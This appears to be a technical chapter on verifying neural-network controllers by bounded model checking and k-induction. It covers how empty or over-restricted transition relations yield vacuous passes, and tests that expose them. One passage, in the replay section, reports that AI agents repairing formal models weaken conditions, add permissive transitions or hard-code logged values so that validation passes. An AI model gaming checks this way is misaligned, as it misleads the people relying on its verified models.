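When a restricted query passes, the engineer has to decide which restriction to lift. *Proof-guided underapproximation-widening for multi-process systems* (2005) presents a method for making this decision in programs where several processes take turns. The method first allows only one order of turns. If the solver finds no violation, the method uses the solver's proof of unsatisfiability to determine which other orders to add and when to stop.

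Applied to a transition relation, the procedure is as follows:

1. Add restrictions to T, keeping each one as a separate constraint.
2. Solve the query. If the solver finds a violation, it is also a violation of T.
3. If the query passes, list the restrictions that the proof used.
4. If the proof used none, the pass also holds for T without any restrictions.
5. Otherwise, remove or loosen the restrictions on the list and solve again.

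Step 4 works because a proof of unsatisfiability derives a contradiction from a subset of the query's constraints. If those constraints all appear in the unrestricted query, that query is unsatisfiable too. The pass applies to the real system only if T contains every real step.

For the small system at depth 3, let the restrictions be d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 0. The unrestricted relation already implies that x₂ is at most 1.5 and that x₃ is at most 2 + d₂. Since 2 + d₂ is at most 2.5, the requirement x < 3 holds without either restriction, and one quick query is enough to show this for all disturbances.

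The requirement x < 2.4 also passes at first, but the proof relies on the restriction d₂ = 0. The engineer lifts that restriction while keeping the first disturbance fixed at d₁ = 0, and the next query returns the violation 0, 1, 2.5.

A solver may also use restrictions that it doesn't need. For example, it could prove x < 3 by calculating that x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 2, which uses both restrictions. The procedure would then lift them unnecessarily and take longer, but its result would still be correct. Dropping one restriction at a time and checking whether the remaining constraints still give a contradiction can shorten the list. This test also works with a verifier that returns only SAT or UNSAT, though each attempt requires another query.

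The procedure terminates if there are finitely many restrictions and every round removes at least one. In the worst case, it removes them all and solves the full query after spending time on the smaller ones. *Proof-guided underapproximation-widening for multi-process systems* reports a practical benefit in preliminary experiments, but these used concurrent processes, not neural controllers.

The procedure is the mirror image of counterexample-guided refinement, with proofs in place of false alarms as the guide.

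### Running a small and a large relation together

An engineer who doesn't know whether a property holds can prepare both a small relation S, which contains only real steps, and a large relation L, which contains all of them. Queries on S and L can run at the same time, and both can stop as soon as S gives a violation or L gives a pass. If they take equal turns on one processor, the total time is at most about twice what the query that settles the question would need alone.

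| | L passes | L has a violation |
|---|---|---|
| S passes | The property holds at this depth | Undecided |
| S has a violation | Impossible if both relations are correct | The property fails |

The combination marked as impossible can still occur in practice. If it does, at least one relation contains an error, because every step in S should also be in L.

In the undecided case, the engineer can use the proof for S to see which restrictions to lift and the violation in L to choose values to try. For example, suppose S allows only d = 0 and L allows every disturbance from −1 to 1. For the requirement x < 2.4, S passes, and the checker may return x = 0, 1, 3 for L, with disturbances of 0 and 1. The second disturbance is impossible, but reducing it to the real limit of 0.5 gives x = 0, 1, 2.5, which is a real violation. If the reduced disturbance had not caused a violation, the engineer could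 have widened S, tightened L and checked both again.

whiRL 2.0 already alternates between two queries in a similar way, although both use the same relation. Amir and colleagues have it run a bounded check, which can refute a property, and then a k-induction query, which can prove it. If neither is conclusive, the tool raises k by 1 and continues until it reaches an answer or a time limit. An engineer could use S for the bounded check and L for k-induction, so that every conclusive answer carries over to the real system. For a safety property, the bounded pass that k-induction relies on has to come from L as well.

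Li and colleagues measured the benefit of a two-sided search on hardware circuits. They keep T exact and approximate the sets of states instead, as described earlier. Their algorithm takes a group of states that can lead to a bad one and uses the solver to check whether any state in the current larger set can step into that group. If so, it adds the states found to the smaller set, which it uses to build counterexamples. If not, it excludes the group from the next larger set, which brings a safety proof closer.

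On 548 problems from a 2015 hardware competition, the algorithm solved 42 that IC3/PDR, a widely used method, could not. It also solved 21 that none of a collection of established methods, including bounded model checking, could solve. Li and colleagues note that it was not better overall and recommend running it alongside the others. Circuits have finitely many states and no ReLUs, so the savings for a neural controller cannot be predicted from these figures.

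## How a relation without runs makes every property pass

An engineer who restricts T on purpose knows that a pass may not apply to the real system, but an engineer can also restrict T by accident. If constraints in T contradict one another, the model may have no runs of the required length. The solver then returns UNSAT whether the controller is safe or dangerous, and this result looks the same as a pass that took hours of search.

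### Why a contradiction counts as a pass

With T = false, the safety query at depth 2 becomes:

∃ x₁, x₂ : I(x₁) ∧ false ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ B(x₂))

A conjunction with a false part is false, so no pair of states satisfies the query, whatever network and bad states the engineer supplies. In the small system, the requirement that x stay below 3 passes, and so does the requirement that x stay at 3 or above, even though the initial state violates it. The same happens at every greater depth. Only the query at depth 1 can still reveal a violation, because it contains no transition.

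The implication that Yang and colleagues use in Reinfier also makes every property pass when T allows no step. No sequence then meets the implication's condition, so it is true, just as it is true that every passenger on an empty bus has a ticket.

A property that requires some run to reach the goal fails when the relation has no runs, because the solver cannot find such a run. Someone will probably investigate that failure, whereas a safety property passes and gives no sign of a problem.

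### How much of the model can be missing

T can have this effect even if it allows some transitions. Suppose an engineer adds the constraint x' ≤ x to see how the small system settles from a high starting value, then forgets to delete it before the next check. From the initial state 0, the real system moves to a value between 0.5 and 1.5. The constraint rules out all of these values, so the initial state has no successor and no run has more than one state.

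T still allows many steps elsewhere. The state can fall or stay level only if N(x) + d is at most 0. Some disturbance d makes this possible when N(x) is at most 0.5, which holds from x = 1.5 upwards. For example, T allows the step from 2 to 1.5. A reader who tried a few steps from high states would find nothing wrong.

Other mistakes remove more of the model or less of it:

| What is missing | Example in the small system | Effect |
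|---|---|---|
| An initial state | I(x) is x = 5, outside the state space | Every property passes at every depth |
| Any step | Extra constraint x' ≥ x + 2, although x never rises by more than 1.5 | Every property passes from depth 2 |
| A step from an initial state | Extra constraint x' ≤ x | Every property passes from depth 2 |
| A run of k states | Extra constraint x' ≥ x + 0.5, which ends every run after at most six states | Every property passes from depth 7 |
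| A run that meets the property's premise | Exact T, with the property "whenever x ≥ 3, the action is positive" | This property passes at every depth, although N(3) = −1 |

In the last row, T is correct and the system has runs of every length. The property passes because no run reaches 3, so the pass gives no information about the controller's action there.

A leftover constraint can also remove only some of the initial states. If the small system could start anywhere from 0 to 2, the constraint x' ≤ x would leave runs only from starts of 1.5 or more. A pass at depth 2 or more would cover only a quarter of the initial range, but the engineer would believe that it covered all of it. The pass would not be vacuous, since a different controller might fail the check.

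### Violations that disappear at greater depth

Eliyahu and colleagues say their safety query is satisfiable exactly when a bad state is reachable "within k or fewer steps". But the formula requires a full run of k states, with T allowing every step, including those after the bad state. The explanation and the formula agree only if every run that reaches a bad state can continue to length k.

With the constraint x' ≤ x, suppose that the initial state, x = 0, is bad. The query at depth 1 returns SAT because of that state. At depth 2 it returns UNSAT, because a run would need a second state and x = 0 has no successor. Increasing the depth has therefore hidden the violation.

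The constraint x' ≥ x + 0.5 has the same effect, but at greater depths. For the requirement x < 2.4, the check passes at depths 1 and 2, because x₂ is at most 1.5. At depth 3 the solver finds the violating run 0, 1.5, 2.5. It also finds violations at depths 4, 5 and 6, the longest of which is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5. From depth 7 on, the requirement passes again. An engineer who ran only the query at depth 10, expecting it to cover the smaller depths, would report that the system is safe.

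A dead end can only be the last state of a run, so the query at depth k finds a bad dead end only when some run reaches it in exactly k states. A run can repeat a loop, however, so a loop without good states that is a counterexample at one depth is also a counterexample at every greater depth.

DeepRM could have this problem because the rule for jobs that do not fit is missing. If T added the job's demand to the usage of a full cluster, the total would exceed the cluster's capacity, and the state would have no successor. With an initial condition that fixes a full cluster and five waiting jobs, the two violations that whiRL found at depth 1 would then disappear at depth 2.

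One remedy is to run the query at every depth from 1 upwards without skipping any. Eliyahu and colleagues recommend starting with small values of k for reasons of cost, and the habit also protects against lost violations if the smallest value is 1. Another is to require T only as far as the bad state:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ (T(x₁, x₂) ∧ B(x₂)) ∨ … ∨ (T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ B(xₖ)))

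This query matches the explanation in words. It recovers violations at dead ends, but it cannot recover those that lie beyond a missing step.

### False proofs for unlimited time

A bounded check that passes on an empty model leads to a false claim about k states, and with k-induction the same mistake can lead to a false claim about all time. With T = false, the liveness query that Amir and colleagues use is UNSAT at k = 2 for every definition of a good state, which counts as a proof. An engineer could "prove" that Aurora eventually raises its rate under some condition and also that it never stops lowering it. whiRL 2.0 stops at the first conclusive answer, so it would not reach a depth where anyone might notice a problem.

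For safety, the induction query contains a transition even at k = 1, because it looks for a state that is not bad followed by a bad one. With T = false there is no such pair, so any safety property that holds in the initial states is proved for unlimited time. Yang and colleagues start the accompanying bounded check at depth 1, which still refutes a property that fails at the start. If an engineer ran that check only at depth 2, even a property that no state satisfies would pass both the bounded check and the induction query.

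A relation that still allows some steps can also give a false proof. Under the constraint x' ≤ x, the state never rises, so no state below 2.4 leads to a state of 2.4 or more. k-induction therefore succeeds at k = 1 for the requirement x < 2.4, even though the real system has the run 0, 1, 2.5, which violates it. The same argument also gives a false proof that x stays below 0.1.

But k-induction doesn't accept every property in this model, because its query can start from states that no run reaches. Suppose x must stay out of the range from 1.5 to 1.9. The sequence 2, 2, …, 2, 1.5 satisfies the induction query at every k, so k-induction never proves the property. The bounded check passes at every depth, although the real system can enter that range in its first step.

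### Where the contradictions come from

For a digital circuit, T usually computes the next state, and every register receives some value. A whiRL user instead writes T as constraints on the next state, and there may be no state that satisfies them all.

Declared bounds often cause trouble because they apply to the next state as well as the current one. If the bounds on x in the small system were 0 and 0.4, the first step would have to land at 0.5 or above, outside the state space. With bounds of 0 and 2, runs would exist, but none could show that the system reaches 2.5.

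Sidrane and colleagues give an example of one pendulum step in which the relation limits both the angle and the angular velocity to between −1 and 1. If the time step is 0.1 seconds, a pendulum at angle 1 and velocity 1 moves to angle 1.1. If an engineer copied the relation unchanged for the second step, this state would have no successor. OVERT avoids this problem by recomputing the ranges. Fixed limits tend to remove the runs an engineer is looking for, because bad states often lie near the edge of the expected range.

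Bounds on a nonlinear function can also contradict each other when a run leaves the range they were made for. Between 0 and 2, the line 2x bounds x² from above, and the tangents x − 0.25 and 3x − 2.25 bound it from below. Between 2 and 2.25, the line 2x is below the curve, so T allows only values that are too small. Beyond 2.25, the second tangent is above the line 2x, so no value satisfies both bounds. At x = 3, the value would have to be at least 6.75 and at most 6.

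Mixed units can empty the whole relation. Amir and colleagues divide Pensieve's buffer size and download times by 10 seconds before the network reads them. Suppose an author declares a scaled buffer between 0 and 3, which means up to 30 seconds, but writes the update in seconds:

b' = max(b − t, 0) + 4

The next value is then always at least 4, so no state has a successor. The same mistake is possible with the count of remaining chunks, which Amir and colleagues scale to lie between 0 and 1. If T subtracted 1 at each step, as it would for an unscaled count, the only possible step would lead from 1 to 0, and no run would have more than two states.

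A wrong index can have the same result, because the combined network has one copy of every input for each state. If an author writes the current count in place of the next one, the rule c' = c − 1 becomes c = c − 1, which is false for every c. In the small system, the same slip turns the relation into:

−0.5 ≤ x − x − N(x) ≤ 0.5

This holds only when N(x) is between −0.5 and 0.5. At x = 0 the action is 1, so the initial state has no successor, although states from 1.5 to 2.5 can now lead to any state. The misprinted formula for the toy network of Eliyahu and colleagues is less harmful because, taken literally, it leaves three of the six inputs free within their bounds, so there are still runs to check.

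### Premises that no run can meet

Assumptions can contradict each other even when each is reasonable alone. Yang and colleagues give a general formula for safety properties that applies the initial condition to every state of the run. In the small system, every state would then have to be 0. Since 0 can't follow 0, no run would exist from depth 2 on, and every property would pass. Their formula for the bounded check applies the condition only to the first state, so the error is probably in the notation, not the tool.

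Their liveness formula has a less obvious weakness, which comes from its premise that no state repeats. Take the small system with its disturbance fixed at 0, whose only run is 0, 1, 2 and then 2 forever, and require that x eventually reach 2.2. At depth 3 the property correctly fails, because 0, 1 and 2 are different and none reaches 2.2. At depth 4 the state 2 appears twice, so no run meets the premise and the property passes, even though the system is permanently stuck at 2. Yang and colleagues describe the premise as optional, and leaving it out would give the correct verdict in this example.

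whiRL's loop query has the opposite gap: it passes whenever states cannot repeat, which is why Pensieve needed bounded liveness.

### A correct model that runs out

A model without mistakes can still have no runs of a given length. Pensieve's T lowers the number of remaining chunks by 1 at each step, and the count can't fall below 0, so a video that starts with c chunks left has runs of at most c + 1 states. If it starts with five, the counts are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so there is no run at depth 7. Every property then passes at that depth, including the first Pensieve property, for which whiRL found violations at every depth from 2 to 8.

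Those published queries had runs because the initial condition, as described, restricts the player's history but not the length of the video, so the solver could choose a long enough video. The violation at depth k comes from a video of k + 1 chunks, the first already downloaded. The second property, which concerns slow downloads, passed at the same depths. If both checks used the same I and T, the violation at depth 8 shows that runs of eight states existed, so the counter was not the reason the second property passed.

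It may still be vacuous because of the zeros in the initial history. Amir and colleagues use a window of eight measurements. The first state contains one real measurement and each step adds another, so the eighth state is the first without zeros. If the condition on slow downloads covers the whole window and at least two states must meet it, no run of eight or fewer states qualifies.

The later proof by Amir and colleagues avoids both problems. They report it at k = 1, where their k-induction query, as printed, contains no transition, so an empty T cannot affect it. The proof also uses download histories that contain no zeros, and it does not constrain the number of remaining chunks.

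The counter would matter again at larger k. If a video never has more than 48 chunks left, no sequence has 50 states, and the liveness query at k = 50 is UNSAT for every definition of a good state. In one sense the result is correct, because a model without infinite runs cannot contain one that avoids good states forever. But it gives no information about the video's resolution.

An author can give such a system longer runs by adding a transition from the final state to itself. This is harmless for safety properties because the extra step reaches no new state, and it lets the query find violations at the end of the video that it had missed. For liveness properties, the transition creates a loop in the final state, so every video that ends in a state that isn't good becomes a counterexample.

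The same repair is dangerous when the dead end comes from an error. If a modeller let x = 0 follow itself in the small system to work around the leftover constraint x' ≤ x, the model's only run would be 0, 0, 0, …. Every requirement that holds at 0 would still pass, and the model would now seem to work because it would have a run of every length.

### Vacuity in hardware verification

Hardware engineers encountered trivial passes long before anyone verified neural controllers. Beatty and Bryant named the problem antecedent failure, which means that a rule of the form "if A, then B" holds because A never happens. For example, if a wiring error prevents all requests, a circuit satisfies the rule that every request receives an answer.

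In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that, in their experience, about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The 20% figure comes from one laboratory's work on circuits, so it can't serve as an estimate for neural controllers. But one of the three sources they name is a handwritten model of the environment, and such a model makes up most of a neural controller's T.

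In 2001, Beer and colleagues gave a definition that covers more than "if–then" rules. A part of a formula does not affect the result in a given model if replacing it with any other formula gives the same verdict. Kupferman and Vardi call a pass vacuous if the formula has such a part. The property "whenever x ≥ 3, the action is positive" passes vacuously in the small system. It would still pass if an engineer replaced "the action is positive" with "the action is negative" or with a statement that is always false.

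Later work qualifies the claim that vacuous passes always point to a real problem. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes that according to published studies, engineers do not regard every vacuity they find as a problem. It adds that some definitions of vacuity require computationally intensive algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for results of no interest. In the small system, the property about x ≥ 3 is harmlessly vacuous because x never gets that high, which is what a designer would want.

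An empty model and a vacuous formula need different repairs. Kupferman and Vardi define vacuity for one formula in one model, so another property of the same model may still pass for good reasons. If the model has no run of k states, however, the query at depth k returns UNSAT for every definition of a bad state. Rewriting the property cannot help, and the engineer has to fix I, T or the bounds of the state space. An empty model is also less likely to have a harmless explanation. A real controlled system nearly always has a next state, so unless the process ends, as a video does, a dead end in T means that the relation omits something the system can do.

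## Tests of the relation before a pass is accepted

Six tests help an engineer find out whether an UNSAT answer comes from a faithful model or an empty one. In the easiest tests, the engineer changes one condition of the query and runs it again. The tests that take more work need recorded data, a known fault or a second proof.

### Any run at all

To check that the model has runs, delete the bad-state condition:

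∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ)

A whiRL user can check whether any run of k states exists by replacing the output condition Q with "true". If this query returns UNSAT, there are no such runs and the original pass is vacuous. The query must use the same k as the original check, because a model can have runs of six states but none of seven.

For a loop query, the test keeps the condition that the run returns to an earlier state and drops only the requirement that no state is good. A model with a counter then correctly fails the test. For k-induction, the test omits the initial condition if the induction query has none.

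A single run satisfies the query, even if T has removed the runs from most initial states. Suppose again that the small system can start anywhere from 0 to 2 and that someone has left the constraint x' ≤ x in T. The solver finds a run from 2, so the test doesn't detect the error. A better test fixes x₁ at several initial states in turn. The query then returns UNSAT at 0 and at 1, which shows that T has removed the runs from those states.

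### A run that meets the premise

Many requirements have the form "whenever A holds, C holds", so a bad state is one where A holds and C does not. Replacing B(x) with A(x) in the safety query shows whether any run meets the premise. For the earlier example, "whenever x ≥ 3, the action is positive", the new query returns UNSAT, which shows that the pass was vacuous.

MELA, a tool that learns models of physical systems under computer control, runs this test automatically. According to *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026), whenever the model checker reports that an if–then requirement holds, MELA checks whether the "if" part is true in any reachable state, and reports the result as vacuous if it never is.

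The same test could settle the doubt about Pensieve's second property. An engineer can delete the condition on the chosen resolution, keep the conditions on the buffer and the download times, and run the query at depths 2 to 8. If the query returns UNSAT, no choice of resolution could have violated the property. If it returns SAT, the zeros in the initial history did not cause the pass.

The test can succeed when T excludes most of the states the premise covers. For the premise x ≥ 1.9, a single run that reaches x = 2 is enough to pass, even if T wrongly excludes every state above 2.

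### A reachable state without a successor

The query for a dead end is:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬∃ x' : T(xₖ, x')

The last part of the test is a condition on every possible x', and most network verifiers do not accept such conditions. When x' is a single number with linear constraints, the author can remove the condition by hand. Each constraint then gives a lower or upper bound on x', and a successor exists unless some lower bound is greater than some upper bound.

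In the small system, the extra constraint x' ≥ x + 0.5 conflicts with the exact relation's bound x' ≤ x + N(x) + 0.5 exactly when N(x) is negative, that is, when x is above 2. The query becomes a search for a run that ends above 2, and at depth 3 the solver returns the run 0, 1, 2.5.

This elimination becomes slow when there are many state variables. A faster check takes states from simulations or from runs the solver has already found, fixes x at each one and uses the solver to search for an x' that T allows. This check covers only the states tried. With either method, the engineer has to compare each dead end with the real system, because some dead ends are correct, such as the end of a video.

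A state that has lost some of its successors but not all of them passes this test.

### Replay of real steps

Suppose someone adds x' ≤ 2 to the exact relation of the small system, perhaps because the system settles at 2 when nothing disturbs it. The requirement x < 2.4 now passes at every depth, although the real system violates it with the run 0, 1, 2.5.

None of the tests so far detects this mistake. The model has runs of every length, such as 0, 1, 2, 2 and so on. The requirement has no premise. Every state also has a successor, because a state x of at most 1 can move to x + 0.5, and any higher state can move to any value from 1.5 to 2.

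Replay can detect a transition relation T that excludes real steps. The engineer takes pairs of consecutive states from a log or a simulator and evaluates T on each pair. For example, if T requires x' ≤ 2, a real step from x = 1 to x = 2.5 violates it, so T is not an over-approximation. Each check takes little computation because both states are known. Most of the work is collecting the steps and matching the logged values to the variables in T. *SysMoBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write formal models of existing software, uses the same method, called trace validation there. It adds logging statements to the software and checks whether each recorded run is a path in the model.

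For Aurora, replay could help answer the question about the newest history entry. If the code ties that entry too closely to the network's output, some logged steps will probably fail the replay.

Some steps may fail only because the log contains rounded numbers. Adding a margin to T is safer than accepting these steps within a small tolerance, which would leave T unchanged, so the solver would still exclude them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) discuss a related problem with counterexamples in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They explain that a tolerance on the constraints changes the problem, since an unsatisfiable query can become satisfiable. The organisers of this annual competition therefore no longer allow any tolerance on a counterexample's inputs. Adding a margin to T also changes the query, so the engineer must run the solver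 again.

T is an over-approximation only if it allows every real step. Replaying a log can disprove this by finding a step that T forbids, but cannot prove it, because a log contains only finitely many of the possible steps. If T allows all of n independently drawn steps, then with 95% confidence it excludes less than about 3/n of the steps that the same procedure would draw, which is 0.03% for 10,000 steps. Consecutive steps of one run are not independent, so the real uncertainty is often greater.

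Excluding even a tiny share of real steps matters because the solver looks for the worst run, not a typical one. If the log contains no disturbance above 0.3, the constraint x' ≤ 2.35 passes every replay but still hides the violation of x < 2.4. Steps recorded under deliberately extreme conditions make a better test than a longer log of ordinary operation.

Replay also cannot detect when T is too large, since T = true passes with any log. *Specula* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents' repairs of formal models that have failed trace validation. The agents tend to weaken conditions, add permissive transitions or hard-code values from the log. The Specula tool therefore also checks each repaired model against facts that the software's protocol must satisfy. Someone writing a transition relation can likewise check it against known facts about the environment, such as the fact that no step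 in the small system may raise x by more than 1.5.

If the steps come from a simulator, replay compares T only with the simulator. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) tests generated simulators by checking their event logs against rules derived from a written specification. This adds a second comparison, but the specification may also differ from the real environment. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) finds a similar limit in a payment workflow. The structure of the code closes the gap between model and program for the workflow's core, but the model of the environment still needs separate validation and some trust.

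### A planted violation

In this test, the engineer changes the system so that it must violate the requirement, then checks whether the solver finds the violation. The engineer can introduce the fault in the controller. If the small system's controller always returns +1, the real system can go from 0 to 1.5 and then to 3, so the requirement x < 2.4 must fail at depth 3. If the relation contains the extra constraint x' ≤ 2, the solver returns UNSAT, which exposes the mistake.

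Alternatively, the engineer can tighten the requirement until the real system is known to violate it, then check that the solver finds a violation. If the relation wrongly includes the constraint x' ≤ 2, the solver still finds a violation of x < 1.9 (the run 0, 1, 2), so that test misses the error. Testing x < 2.2 exposes it, because the solver finds no violation although the real system has one. The violation used in the test should therefore be close to the one the engineer is worried about.

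The violation is best planted at the smallest depth at which it can occur, because a deeper query can return UNSAT even with the exact relation. For example, the controller that always returns +1 gives UNSAT at depth 10. Each step adds at least 0.5, so a run of ten states would end at 4.5 or more, outside the state space.

In ordinary software, a planted fault can go undetected because the specification is weak or because the fault doesn't change the program's behavior. *MutDafny* (2025) generated 118,458 slightly altered versions of 794 programs written in Dafny, a language in which programs carry formal specifications. On average, a program's specifications detected 82% of its altered versions. Of 284 undetected versions examined more closely, 77 pointed to a weak specification, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and 50 were inconclusive. An engineer who plants a fault in a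 controller should therefore confirm by simulation that it causes a violation.

A test can also detect a planted fault for the wrong reason. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a specification that consists only of "true" and so requires nothing. It still scores 0.09 on a measure based on planted faults, because the verifier could not prove an unrelated range check in one altered program. With a transition relation, the solver may reach the planted violation through an impossible step, so the engineer should replay the counterexample before counting the test as a success.

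### The controller's part in the proof

An unsatisfiable core is a set of constraints from the query that already contradict one another. If it contains no constraint that describes the network, the requirement would have passed with any controller.

For the small system with the requirement x < 2.4, the initial condition, the added constraint x' ≤ 2 and the bad-state condition form an unsatisfiable core that does not include the network. The first state is 0, every later state is at most 2, and a bad state is at least 2.4, so no state can be bad whatever the network outputs.

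*Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) extends the idea to proofs for all depths. The method splits T into parts joined by "and" and looks for a subset from which the property can still be proved. In one example, a filter computes a function f of its input and previous output, then adds the absolute value of f to the previous output. Starting from 0, the output can never be negative, whatever f is. If a neural network computed f, we would learn nothing about the network by proving this property.

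Ghassabani and colleagues also consider the most general system that satisfies a property P, which can start in, and move to, any state that satisfies P. They call this system disappointing because it has no connection to the original one. The constraint x' ≤ 2 has nearly the same effect on the small system, since it implies x' < 2.4 and so assumes what the engineer wants to prove.

To test whether a pass depends on the network, the engineer replaces N(x) in T with a free variable u, which can be any action the hardware permits, and solves the query again. This works even if the verifier returns only SAT or UNSAT. If the result is still UNSAT, the proof did not need the network. With the exact relation and the requirement x < 3, the result changes to SAT if u can be as high as 1, because the run 0, 1.5, 3 becomes possible, so that pass does depend on the controller.

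If the network appears in the unsatisfiable core, the pass does not necessarily depend on it. A solver can use the network without needing it, just as it can use unnecessary restrictions. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) notes that proofs from bounded model checking may contain useless steps. Minimal cores are also not unique, so two solvers may return different ones for the same query. Replacing the network with a free variable and repeating the check avoids both problems.

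T may be wrong even when a proof needs the network. The table shows three mistakes that each make x < 2.4 pass at depth 3, although the real system violates it. The requirement has no premise, so the premise test does not apply.

| Test | Extra constraint x' ≤ x | Extra constraint x' ≤ 2 | Disturbance limited to ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any run of three states | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Reachable dead end | Detected | Missed | Missed |
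| Replay of 0, 1, 2.5 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Planted controller that always returns +1 | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Network replaced by a free action | Detected | Detected | Missed |

Only replay detects the narrowed disturbance, and it succeeds only because the log happens to include a disturbance of 0.5.

### A toy query that passes with any relation

The worked example that Eliyahu and colleagues use to introduce whiRL shows how little a pass can depend on T. Its network has two inputs, a and b, and computes:

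- h₁ = ReLU(a + 2b + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(−5a + b + 2)
- g₁ = ReLU(−2h₁ + h₂ + 1) and g₂ = ReLU(3h₁ + h₂ − 3)
- y = g₁ − 2g₂

The requirement is that y stay below 10 in a run of three states, but two cases show that y never exceeds 4 on any input. Neither h₁ nor h₂ can be negative.

If 3h₁ + h₂ is at most 3, then h₂ is at most 3, so g₁ and y are both at most 4.

If 3h₁ + h₂ is more than 3, then g₂ is positive. When g₁ is 0, y is negative. Otherwise y = (−2h₁ + h₂ + 1) − 2(3h₁ + h₂ − 3) = 7 − 8h₁ − h₂. Since h₂ is more than 3 − 3h₁, y is less than 4 − 5h₁, which is at most 4.

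The output reaches 4 at a = −0.3 and b = −0.5. The network drawing shows nine weights, one fewer than a fully connected network of this shape has. The formulas above set the missing weight to 1. If it is 0 instead, y is at most 8 for inputs of −1 or more, which is still below 10.

The requirement therefore passes with the intended relation, in which both inputs rise or fall together by at most 1/2, with the printed relation, with T = true and with T = false. *LASA* (2025) restates a theorem from research on vacuity that a part of a formula has no effect on the result exactly when replacing it by "true" and by "false" gives the same verdict. By this standard, T has no effect here. The pass depends only on the network, and one query on a single copy of it would have been enough.

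This matters because the relation that Eliyahu and colleagues print contains the indexing error described earlier and differs from the intended one in other ways. Its second constraint links the second input of the first state to the first input of the second state, and depends on the second output instead of the first. The upper bounds are also misprinted as i instead of 1, so the sixth input could be as high as 6.

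Other requirements and tests can tell these relations apart:

| Check at depth 3 | Intended T | Printed T | T = true | T = false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y stays below 10 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Planted violation: y stays above −10 | Violation | Violation | Violation | Pass |
| Replay of the step from (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5) | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Known fact: from (1, 1), the first input stays at 0 or above | Pass | Violation | Violation | Pass |

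The planted violation works because y is −18 at (1, 1), as Eliyahu and colleagues calculate. In the replayed step, y is negative at (0, 1), so both inputs should fall, but the printed relation forbids the step because it requires the second input of that state to be no larger than the first. The known fact holds because two steps can lower an input by at most 1 in total. Under both the printed relation and T = true, the first input can be −1 in the third state.

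Many important requirements depend on what follows each action. *BehaVerify* (2026) describes a drone that uses a neural network to reach a target. The requirement that it reach the target held only when the network had perfect accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.9995, the network repeatedly chose an action that made no progress, and the drone stopped short of the target. This failure is hard to express as a query about the network alone, so the verdict depends on T.

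### Proof certificates and tests of the solver

All these tests depend on the solver working correctly. Neural network verifiers are complex programs, and they can wrongly return UNSAT because of a programming error or inaccurate arithmetic. A reported pass is harder to check than a reported violation, which can be checked by running the network on the counterexample. Ladner and colleagues write that even the competition's organisers generally do not know the correct answer in advance. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organisers can penalise a false pass only if some tool finds a valid counterexample.

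In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted violations for this purpose. They trained 26 networks to classify nearly all inputs in a given region correctly but to fail at chosen points. Because many verifiers start with a quick search for counterexamples, the team kept only the 206 points that strong attacks failed to find. They also included cases without a planted violation so that developers could not assume every property was false.

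Three of the four verifiers tested reported false properties as proved. In α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the cause was a wrong assumption in a shared library about average-pooling layers, which replace groups of neighbouring values with their mean. The developers have since corrected it. The 2023 version of Marabou, the solver behind whiRL, gave 29 false passes on networks with smooth activation functions or attention layers. The cause is unknown, but the 2024 version gave no false passes on the networks it supported. No verifier gave a false pass on fully connected ReLU networks, the type that whiRL checked for Aurora.

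The benchmark entered the competition in a different form. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in that form has a violation, so any UNSAT answer probably indicates an error in the verifier.

A proof certificate can prove that a particular result is right, whereas a good benchmark record cannot. The certificate records the verifier's reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes such a certificate as a tree in which each branching decides whether one ReLU is active or inactive. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers for the linear constraints. The checker multiplies the constraints by these numbers, adds them up and confirms that the sum cannot be satisfied.

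For the small system with the exact relation and the requirement x < 3, the main branching at depth 3 separates the two cases of the second ReLU worked out earlier. In both cases, combining the constraints with x₃ ≥ 3 gives the contradiction 3 ≤ 2.5.

Certificates can become very large. Isac and colleagues trace which intermediate results each proof used and delete the others. Their best method reduced average proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, depending on the benchmark, while verification took 7% to 20% longer. The multipliers also help find a core, because a constraint whose multiplier is 0 throughout the proof did not contribute to it directly.

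The checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker uses floating-point arithmetic, which can introduce rounding errors. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a first checker for neural network proofs that is itself proven correct.

A valid certificate proves only that the constraints given to the solver contradict one another. If T contains x' ≤ 2, the certificate for x < 2.4 combines x₃ ≥ 2.4 with x₃ ≤ 2 to derive 2.4 ≤ 2. A checker would correctly accept this proof, although the real system violates the requirement. The certificate does not show where x' ≤ 2 came from or whether it holds in the environment.

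### What to report

A reader can judge a pass only if its report states T in full, the depth k, and the tests with their results. The report should also give the bounds of the state space and the initial condition, since they can exclude runs as T can. It should show T in the form the solver received, because a simplified formula may hide an indexing error or introduce one. If a test failed and the author then changed T, the report should describe the change and give results from the final version only.

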